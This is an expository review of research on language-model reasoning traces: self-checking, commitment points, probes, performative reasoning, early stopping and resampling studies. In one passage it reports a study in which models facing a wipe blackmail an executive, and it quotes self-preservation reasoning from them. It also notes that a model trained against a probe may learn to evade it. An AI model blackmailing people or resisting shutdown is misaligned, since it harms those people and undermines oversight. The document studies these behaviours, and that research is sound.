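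A model may also stop thinking partly because it has repeated itself. When the researchers added a second, neutrally worded sentence after a proposal, all three models became more likely to stop thinking soon afterwards. A confidently worded sentence had a larger effect than either the neutral sentence or changing the activations at one token.

### Do later solutions do harm?

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* that a model's first solution is usually its best and that the solutions it explores afterwards can mislead it. This goes further than saying that checking is mostly redundant. They sorted traces by whether the first solution was right and whether the later ones changed the outcome, leaving out traces that were right throughout.

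| Model and benchmark | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 15.5% | 79.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 13.0% | 79.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 14.4% | 82.7% | 2.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, GPQA-Diamond | 21.2% | 77.9% | 0.9% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they omit the most common kind of trace. Qwen3-8B's final accuracy on AIME 2025 was 61.1%. If the table describes final answers, about 6% of all the model's traces went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Its first solutions would then have been right about 65% of the time, and later solutions would have lowered its accuracy by about four points.

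The paper's own test of stopping early doesn't support this. A program repeatedly asked the model for its current answer and ended the thinking once the replies agreed. On its own, this method changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points for each model on each of five benchmarks. If later solutions did substantial harm, stopping early should have raised accuracy, although the program didn't necessarily stop right after the first solution.

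The result also conflicts with *First Try Matters*, in which all eight models gained accuracy on AIME 2025 after their first candidate answer. The different units may explain part of the conflict. A model can give a wrong answer and correct it a few lines later within the same solution. *First Try Matters* would count this as a gain from reflection, whereas Jiang and colleagues would presumably count it as a successful first solution.

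One proposed explanation for the supposed harm is the way errors spread. A language model found the errors in each solution, and another rated from 1 to 5 how likely each earlier error was to have caused a later one. If the rating was high enough, the later error became a branch of the earlier one. Otherwise it started a new tree, so the errors in a solution formed a "forest". In Qwen3-8B's traces on MATH-500, first solutions averaged 3.9 trees with 5.6 errors each, while later solutions averaged 5.6 trees with 7.7 errors each.

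That is roughly 22 errors in a typical first solution, from a model that answers 95.9% of these problems correctly. The judge must have counted many harmless slips or false alarms, so the size of the forest is a poor measure of a solution's quality. The paper's tables also give identical percentage reductions in these error statistics on three benchmarks, which is another reason to treat the figures with caution.

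One experiment tested whether Qwen3-8B could still fix an early mistake when told about it. During the first solution, it made a real correction 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it reworded the text but kept reasoning from the error 64.2% of the time and refused to change anything 31.1% of the time, leaving about 5% for real corrections. Having already given an answer may have made the model less likely to change its reasoning, or the mistake may have been too far back in the text.

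### How context shortens the checking

The amount of checking also depends on text unrelated to the problem. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models the same problems alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, and after an unrelated exchange in the same conversation. Traces were up to 74% shorter when other text came before the problem.

On MATH-500, most of the reduction came after the first candidate answer.

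| Model | Tokens before the first candidate, alone / after Shakespeare | Tokens after it, alone / after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 / 698 (−12%) | 2,624 / 1,677 (−36%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 / 516 (−10%) | 4,115 / 2,029 (−51%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 / 638 (−3%) | 1,273 / 589 (−54%) |

An earlier exchange had a similar but smaller effect. The models found an answer about as quickly as before and then checked it less. The extra text didn't confuse them. In the Qwen3-32B traces the researchers read, the model mentioned Shakespeare only in passing and dismissed it as irrelevant.

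A shorter trace could have needed less checking, so Rodionov and colleagues also compared the two prompts using the same partial traces. They removed the last 64 tokens from traces that Qwen3-32B had written after the Shakespeare extract and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its thinking 21% of the time with the problem alone in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before it. With the Shakespeare, "wait" and "but" also appeared about half as often. The preceding reasoning was identical, so the difference must come from the context.

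The model also rated the same reasoning more favourably when the long extract came first. It gave the highest confidence rating to 62.0% of the traces it had written with the problem alone when it rated them without the extract, and to 90.4% when it rated them with the extract. This fits the finding that raising a model's confidence makes it check less, although this experiment did not change confidence directly.

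The models checked less with the Shakespeare extract, and their accuracy also fell. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 74.5% to 67.8% and Gemma 4 31B from 72.7% to 67.0%. To find out whether more checking would help, the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the shortened traces. Accuracy then rose to 68.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and 68.3% for Gemma with the extract still there, and to 69.3% and 71.8% with it removed.

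When the models checked again without the distraction, Gemma recovered most of its loss, but Qwen3.5 recovered less than a quarter. The rest of the loss may come from the work before the first candidate answer, which the researchers didn't measure on these harder problems.

Restoring the length of the trace isn't enough to restore accuracy either. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant context added. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation came before a MATH-500 problem, the model's traces averaged 2,606 tokens, up from 1,611 before this training and close to the 2,869 it wrote for the problem alone. Its accuracy was 89.8%, barely above the 89.1% before training and well below the 96.1% without the extra context.

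### Prompting for a deeper check

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* examined how models check their answers. In the traces it analysed, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers after stating them, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ-32B corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. When checking, the models mostly repeated their earlier reasoning and rarely considered why an attempt might have failed.

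The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had given a wrong answer and failed to correct it. They cut the trace after the wrong answer and used instructions and examples to prompt a fuller reflection. The model had to look for the cause of a failure, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and adjust its strategy. It then reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases.

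This shows that the models could fix many of their errors, even though they rarely did so unprompted. It is weaker evidence that the deeper kind of reflection was responsible, because some new attempts would have succeeded by chance, and the paper reports no comparison in which the models simply tried again from the same point. Asking a model to explain a failure also gives it a hint that its answer was wrong, and in this experiment the answer always was. In normal use, nobody knows which answers are wrong, and the same prompt might lead a model to abandon right answers too. The experiment included no right answers, so it can't show how often that would happen.

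Ordinary checks may also be getting better. In MiniMax-M2, a newer model analysed in the same way, right answers came with a larger share of self-monitoring than wrong ones, unlike in the earlier models. But this compares answers to different questions, so it doesn't establish that the checks made the answers right.

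## When the answer is settled

A model may settle on its first candidate answer before stating it in the trace. To find out whether it has, researchers have to read the model's answer at points where the trace doesn't give one, mostly using forced answering and probes.

### Forced answering and the commitment point

Forced answering takes four steps:

1. Cut the trace after one of its sentences or paragraphs.
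2. Add the marker that ends the thinking and the beginning of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Record the answer that the model gives and the probabilities behind it.
4. Repeat this for every other cut.

The result is a curve of the answer's probability over the trace. The table shows an invented example for the divisor problem, where the model's final answer is 24.

| Cut after | What the step does | Forced answer | Probability of 24 |
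|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | | 18 | 10% |
| Step 1 | Restates the question | 18 | 12% |
| Step 2 | Factorises 360 | 24 | 48% |
| Step 3 | Multiplies the exponents and gets 6 | 6 | 7% |
| Step 4 | Lists a few divisors | 6 | 15% |
| Step 5 | Points out that an exponent can be 0 | 24 | 88% |
| Step 6 | Adds one to each exponent | 24 | 94% |
| Step 7 | Multiplies and writes "24" | 24 | 99% |
| Step 8 | Repeats the multiplication | 24 | 99% |
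| Step 9 | Counts the divisors in pairs | 24 | 98% |
| Step 10 | Concludes | 24 | 99% |

The commitment point is the step after which the model's answer no longer changes, which here is step 5. Step 2 doesn't qualify because the model then changed its answer to 6.

Half of the trace comes after the commitment point. In step 6, the model has settled on an answer, but the text hasn't stated it yet. In steps 8 to 10, the model checks an answer the text has already stated. Both parts could count as performative reasoning, which is text that reads as deliberation although the model's answer is already settled internally.

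Researchers can locate the commitment point only in hindsight. If the count in step 9 had led the model to change its answer to 22, the commitment point would have been step 9. By definition, therefore, nothing after the commitment point changes the answer. Researchers can measure how early the point comes and test whether a program can detect it when the model reaches it.

### Attention probes

Forced answering needs an extra run of the model for every cut. A probe is cheaper because it uses activations that the model has already computed. An ordinary probe reads the activations at a single token, which works badly for long traces because few tokens carry information about the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, therefore used attention probes, which combine all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, an attention probe computes

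$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}, \qquad P(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_j a_j h_j\Big)$$

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, and *a*ⱼ is the weight the probe gives it. The matrix *W* turns the weighted average into a probability for each possible answer. Training fits *q* and *W* on traces cut at random points to predict the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is right.

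The researchers tested the probes on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice 88.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for a single-token probe. An attention probe trained on random labels was right 28.2% of the time, about the same as guessing.

### Easy and hard questions

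Boppana and colleagues compared their probes and forced answering with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read only the text. Given part of a trace, the monitor named the option that the model seemed to favour, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. They instructed it not to solve the question itself.

The models tested were gpt-oss-120b and an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

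To measure this, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and compared the average slopes:

$$\text{performativity rate} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% over the trace while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%, the rate is about 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43. A rate near 0 means the two improve together.

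| Model | MMLU-Redux, probe / forced answering | GPQA-Diamond, probe / forced answering |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 / 0.505 | 0.012 / 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 / 0.334 | 0.227 / 0.185 |

The paper concludes that models reason performatively on easy questions and genuinely on hard ones. This describes R1 much better than gpt-oss, whose performativity rate on GPQA-Diamond is still more than half its rate on MMLU-Redux.

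The rate can also be misleading because it compares slopes. If the monitor stayed 50 points behind the probe throughout, the rate would be 0, even though the monitor never caught up. R1's near-zero rate on GPQA-Diamond also doesn't mean that its answers were undecided at the start. At the beginning of the trace, the probe and forced answering were both wrong on the same 40% or so of questions, so at least one of them was right on about 60%. With two independent random guesses among four options, at least one would be right only 44% of the time.

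The instructions also forbid the monitor from working out the answer itself, which on an easy question would often let a capable monitor predict R1's answer. The gap on MMLU-Redux therefore shows that the answer has not yet appeared in the text, but not that the model is concealing anything a well-informed reader couldn't guess.

Larger models appear to settle earlier on the same questions. The researchers repeated the MMLU-Redux test with four distilled versions of R1.

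| Model | Probe accuracy, averaged over the trace |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 88.0% |

The probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and monitor, especially early on. This fits the idea that reasoning about a question is performative only when the model already knows the answer. But R1 differs from its distilled versions in training as well as size, and most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed, perhaps because probe training was unstable. Some of the trend may therefore be due to probe quality.

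### Two traces and an early exit

Two of R1's traces on MMLU-Redux illustrate the difference. One answers a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

The other question is about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The line uses `print` without brackets, which worked in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3. The probe slightly favoured the Python 2 answer at first, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

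Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to end the thinking early. Once the probe's confidence in an option passed a threshold, they took that option as the answer. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU-Redux, R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% and saved 50%. The abstract lists different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, but no thresholds. The GPQA-Diamond test had only 157 questions, so a 3% loss there is only a few answers.

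The Python question shows the risk. A threshold of 90% could have stopped R1 before step 38, with the wrong answer.

### Do reconsiderations mark a change of answer?

If R1 wrote "wait" just as often when its answer was settled, the word would be only for show. The researchers had Gemini label three kinds of "inflection point" in the traces: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They called a trace highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

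| Model | Highly confident traces | Inflection points per step, highly confident | Inflection points per step, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. In a trace of 100 steps, R1 would have about two inflection points if it was confident throughout and four or five otherwise. Together with the overall rates (0.038 per step for R1 and 0.089 for gpt-oss), the table's rates imply that about 15% of R1's inflection points and 10% of gpt-oss's were in highly confident traces. The other group is also broader than the abstract suggests, because it would include a trace that stayed at 85% confidence throughout, with no shift in belief.

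The comparison also mixes easy and hard questions, so difficulty could explain part of the gap.

The researchers therefore looked within each trace for inflection points in the ten steps after a probe shift, which they defined as a change of 20% or more in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in other windows on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss on MMLU-Redux, 59% of windows after a shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of other windows, but on GPQA-Diamond reconsiderations were less common after a shift. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the threshold.

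Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that they found no consistent local pattern. The evidence suggests that models reconsider more often on questions where they are unsure, but it doesn't show that a given reconsideration happens when the answer changes.

### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, published in June 2026, used forced answering after every sentence. It covered gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The researchers defined the boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence most:

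$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Here *pᵢ* is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence *i*. In the divisor table, which lists probabilities only for the answer 24, the largest rise comes at step 5.

In gpt-oss-20b's traces, confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final level. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest, so a single sentence often took the model from no firm answer to its final one. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its initial and final levels in every trace the researchers analysed. They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

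Many traces gave other answers before the boundary. The researchers call an answer a mid-guess if the model gives it with high confidence and later abandons it. Traces by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 averaged 688 tokens with a mid-guess and 306 without one. Different rollouts of the same question often had the same mid-guesses, so these seem to reflect the problem rather than random variation.

The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and after 43% to 68% in those of gpt-oss-20b. The paper concludes that the boundary's position depends more on the model family than on difficulty. This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, but the boundary study excluded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without thinking, and those cases make the reasoning on MMLU-Redux look so performative.

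The researchers also tested the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025. In one version they changed numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it. In the other they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, changes before the boundary | Answer unchanged, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
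| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changes before the boundary did much more damage, but the comparison favours that result because those changes left the model no undamaged text to rely on, while changes after the boundary left the whole original derivation intact. Changing half of the later numbers still changed the model's answer 28% of the time. Later text can therefore affect the answer if it contradicts the earlier text, even if it normally has no effect because it agrees.

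According to the paper's abstract, a probe that detects the boundary while the model is writing shortens traces by up to 55% with negligible impact on performance. The conclusion gives the reduction as up to 35%. The 55% figure is for Gemma on MATH-500, where the probe triggered too early in 16% of traces and missed the boundary in 25%.

The detailed accuracy results are for gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, the model kept 89% of its accuracy with a saving of 39%. When the probe had to detect a final answer five sentences in a row, the model kept 98% with a saving of 26%. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. Stopping at a fixed percentage of the trace was worse on every benchmark, so the probe detects something useful, but the loss of accuracy isn't always negligible.

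### Commitment in yes-or-no tasks

A probe needs training, and its errors can blur the commitment point. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this by calculating the model's preference directly from its own probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they define

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

at each token, where each probability is that of a phrase stating the answer. A positive *δ* favours yes. The commitment time is the earliest token from which the model consistently favours its eventual answer, provided that *δ* is at least 2 in size at that token. That corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The lead is the number of tokens between this time and the first point where a program can read the answer in the text.

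They also explain why letting the model continue normally from the middle of a trace doesn't show whether it had already settled on an answer. With randomness switched off, the model will write the same text again and reach the same answer either way.

In their main test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in five lines: two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and a verdict. The verdict came after about 43 tokens, and the average lead was 17 tokens. Across the four versions of the test, the average lead ranged from 17 to 31 tokens.

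This lead overstates how far the model was ahead of its text, because the program counts the answer as visible only when it reaches the verdict. A reader can tell whether the total is even as soon as it appears in the text, and the next line states the answer. A shorter lead remained in a stricter replication.

The measure tracks the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In a version where the model compared two sums, it was wrong 16% of the time, and in eight wrong traces it had settled on its wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it. Zhang and colleagues say that settling on an answer early doesn't make the later text irrelevant.

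### Comparing the model with its text at each step

Li, Yang and colleagues compared nine models on seven benchmarks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026). They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer to get a probability for each token. They counted a model as committed at a step if the correct answer's token had a probability above 30%. They also checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

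The paper sorts the disagreements into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, is the "confabulated step", where the text continues but the probability hardly changes. The paper interprets these as steps written after the model has committed to an answer.

Both percentages are uncertain because the method looks for the correct answer rather than the model's own. A model that is committed to a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. A short answer, such as a letter or "true", can also appear in the text long before the model settles on it. The results vary in ways that suggest such problems. On MMLU-Pro, the agreement was 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and there is no obvious reason for the middle size to be so different.

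Two interventions give better evidence about the confabulated steps. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy (−0.2 points), while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This difference could partly be due to where the cuts fell, because a later cut leaves more of the reasoning in place.

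### Training against text after commitment

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried to train models to stop writing once they had settled on an answer. They used forced answering to label the steps of sample traces and trained an attention probe to recognise steps after commitment. During reinforcement learning, the probe scored each new rollout using a frozen copy of the original model. If the average score reached a threshold *τ*, the rollout got no reward:

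$$\tilde{r} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar{p} < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward for a correct answer, and *p̄* is the probe's average score. The method also set the advantage of such rollouts to zero, so the model learned nothing from them.

Their commitment point is the first cut where the forced answer is correct, even if the answer changes afterwards. In the divisor table, that would be step 2, so steps 3 to 10 would all count as performative, including step 5, which corrected the mistake. Training on these labels may therefore have led the probe to penalise some useful corrections.

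| Task | Flagged by the probe, ordinary training / filtered training | Accuracy, ordinary / filtered | Change in trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% / 0.0% | 77.8% / 83.0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% / 7.6% | 21.4% / 18.3% | −4% |
| Tool use | 52.7% / 46.8% | 52.9% / 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% / 0.8% | 62.4% / 62.4% | +5% |

The paper reports reductions in flagged traces of 11% to 100%. The 100% reduction was on GSM8K, where flagged traces fell from three to zero out of 500. The only large change was on LiveCodeBench, from 35 traces to 10 out of 131. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell by four problems when the researchers tested the final model with randomness switched off. The paper's main table instead gives the highest accuracy during training, which rose from 30% to 37%.

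The LiveCodeBench traces also became only 4% shorter, although the probe flagged far fewer of them. The model may have learned to write text that the probe scores lower rather than to stop sooner. GPT-4.1, used as an outside judge, rated 73% of the filtered model's traces as faithful, compared with 49% of the ordinary model's, which gives some support to the paper's claim. But when a judge compared pairs of traces, it found more padding in the ordinary model's trace only 57% of the time.

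Penalising length directly gave the shortest traces on LiveCodeBench, but the share that the probe flagged rose to 37.4%. A shorter trace can still consist largely of text after the commitment point, because a length penalty applies equally to that text and to the work before it.

### Objections and replies

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown with explicit backtracking. Probes could predict from its activations whether its final answer would be right. By the end of the trace, they ranked a right trace above a wrong one about 94% of the time. Yet when the researchers pushed the activations along the directions they had found, the model didn't reliably do better. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' yes-or-no task, steering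 shifted *δ* slightly but changed none of the final answers.

Forced answering largely avoids this objection, because the model itself uses the information to answer. For R1 and gpt-oss-120b, it gave results similar to those from the probes. Li and colleagues respond to the objection with an intervention. They changed the activations along the direction of the correct answer's token, which switched answers between right and wrong in up to 55% of cases. But that figure comes from 20 questions and the most effective of several intervention strengths. The effect was also strongest in late layers, where changing that direction is close to banning the token. The result shows that the model needs the direction to state the answer, but not that it relied on the direction while reasoning.

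Models rarely have to answer in the middle of a thought, and forcing them to may make them pick an answer they would otherwise have left open. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 distillations, forced answers became less accurate predictors of the final answer in the second half of the trace, even though the models had more of their reasoning to go on. Results from forced answering alone are therefore doubtful for those models. For R1 itself, the probe provides a check because it reads the activations without interrupting the trace.

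Another objection is that multiple-choice questions make early answers too easy to predict, because a model can favour one of four options that looks familiar without having worked anything out. But the format can't explain everything, because GPQA-Diamond also has four options and R1 showed almost no gap there. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also found long stretches of text after commitment on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, which aren't multiple choice. This shows that models often settle well before the end on open-ended problems. The paper can't show how often they have settled before they start, because it excluded traces for problems the model could answer correctly without thinking.

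Text after the commitment point may be worth writing even if it doesn't change the answer. A check that confirms the answer looks redundant afterwards, but it could have found a mistake, and the commitment point would then have come later. This matters in practice, since stopping early causes a small loss on MMLU-Redux and a larger one on ZebraLogic, and *First Try Matters* also found a loss.

Defenders of early stopping can reply that most checks still aren't worth the extra computation, and the computation saved on easy questions supports them. Researchers study a separate question, how much a particular sentence contributes, by resampling the trace from that sentence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* notes that it measured only how the later text affects a forced answer. That text might still help the model judge its own confidence or handle follow-up questions, but the paper tested neither.

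## Which steps change the answer

A sentence in a trace can affect the answer directly or by leading the model to write other text that does. Suppose a researcher deletes "I have to add one to each exponent first" from the divisor trace. If the rest of the trace stays in place, the later text still contains 24, so the deletion will probably change nothing. If the model has to answer immediately, it can't carry out the step the sentence describes. Resampling avoids both problems because the model generates the rest of the trace again from that point.

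### How resampling works

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence in four steps:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model finish it another 100 times. Each time, it writes a new sentence in place of the original.
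3. Discard the rollouts from step 2 in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

They call the result counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

*S* is the original sentence and *T* is its replacement. *A* is the final answer when the trace keeps *S*, and *A′* is the final answer when the trace continues from *T*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of *A* and *A′*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

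The table shows an invented example for the sentence about adding one to each exponent.

| Rollouts | End in 24 | End in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the original sentence | 95 | 5 |
| 60 with a replacement of similar meaning | 57 | 3 |
| 40 with a replacement of different meaning | 10 | 30 |

With the original sentence, 95% of the answers are 24, compared with only 25% when it is replaced by a different one. The importance is therefore 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.95) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.05), or about 1.70. Without step 3, all 100 replacements would count, 67% of the answers would be 24, and the importance would be only 0.39. The sentence would look less important just because the model usually generates it anyway.

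The researchers compared meanings with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate becomes unreliable when a sentence has fewer than about ten different replacements. An embedding model may also produce nearly the same list for "= 6" and "= 24", in which case the filter would discard the replacements that matter most for a calculation.

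### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation. They chose ten mathematics questions that the model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time and took one right and one wrong trace for each question. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. They left out sentences that came after the answer had become practically certain.

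Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, were more important on average than calculations and recalled facts, which made up more than half of all sentences. Self-checking sentences, which the study treated as a separate category, also scored low. An 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation gave similar results on the same questions.

Forced answering instead ranked calculations as the most important steps. A plan contains no result, so an answer forced immediately after it is usually no better than one forced before it. The calculation that follows changes the forced answer, so the method gives it all the credit, even if the plan made that calculation almost inevitable.

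For example, in one trace the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts towards an answer of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. Between sentences 6 and 12, the chance that the model will end up with 19 falls steadily. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rises sharply. Forced answering misses this turning point because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Later, the model gets 419,430, works out that this needs 19 binary digits, and notices the conflict with its earlier 20.

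Sentence 13 comes close to a real aha moment because it changes the method and greatly raises the chance of a right answer. But it is one example from a study of 20 traces on questions chosen because their outcome was uncertain.

An important sentence can also support a wrong answer. The same method can measure how much one sentence raises the probability of a later one. In another trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It finds 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. It later writes that it will check the hundreds place again "just to be thorough", and that sentence raises the probability of its final-answer sentence by 41 percentage points. Its hundreds count was already right, but it had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so the correct difference is 90.

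The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. Some parts of the network direct most of their attention to a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. This only partly supports the resampling results. The rank correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences was just 0.22, and self-checks received a lot of attention but had little effect on the answer.

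### Content that comes back

Replacing a sentence once may understate its role, because the model can write much the same thing a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. The model could have written many other traces, and one trace can't show which of its ideas would appear in almost all of them and which appeared by chance.

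They therefore resample repeatedly. If the content of a removed sentence reappears, they cut the trace there and resample again, until the content stays away. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate its importance from rollouts in which nothing similar appears at any later position *j*:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

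They tested this on a scenario adapted from research at Anthropic. A model managing a company's email learns from the inbox that it will be wiped at 5 p.m. and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including an updated DeepSeek-R1, and resampled each sentence 100 times.

All types of sentence looked about equally important by the simpler measure, but sentences that planned the blackmail stood out by the stricter one. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003), and the models dropped them after one to four rounds.

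Plans score high partly because of the method, since a rollout that never contains a plan to threaten the executive will rarely end in a threat. The low score for self-preservation doesn't show that the motive was absent. The prompt already includes an instruction for the model to consider its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", so removing a sentence that repeats this concern may have little effect. Macar and colleagues don't regard the result as definitive evidence about the models' motives.

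The same study found that inserted text has more effect if the model would have written it itself. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or from elsewhere in the same model's output, barely changed the outcome. Sentences that the model generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Experiments that insert a fixed phrase such as "Wait" may therefore underestimate the effect of the model's own reconsiderations.

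This objection is weaker for mathematics, where the model ignored 32.3% of its own resampled sentences, compared with 9.2% of the handwritten ones.

Sometimes no single sentence decides the answer. In one experiment, researchers gave the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation multiple-choice questions, along with a note saying that a professor favoured a certain wrong option. They chose 40 traces in which the model gave that option without mentioning the note. They then removed the note, gave the model longer and longer opening sections of each trace, and let it continue 100 times from each point. The share of continuations that ended in the professor's option usually rose gradually. The note seems to have biased many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the note was there.

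A sentence can also predict the answer almost perfectly while barely affecting it. When Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants, the answer was no 99% of the time when the reasoning included "Therefore, the answer is no", but the sentence had a tiny effect because the earlier text had already led to a no. Sentences pointing out that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a yes by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

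Effects this small are hard to generalise. Macar and colleagues write that calling an applicant overqualified strongly encouraged rejection, but in their tables the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview for four of the eight résumés.

### The true-thinking score

Resampling every sentence is expensive. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use a cheaper test that doesn't regenerate any of the trace. They change the numbers in a step by 1 to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and see how this affects the probability of the model's original answer when it has to answer immediately. They do this under two conditions:

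- With the earlier steps intact, the test measures necessity, or whether the model needs this step when everything before it is right.
- With the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, it measures sufficiency, or whether this step can still lead the model to the original answer.

The true-thinking score is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

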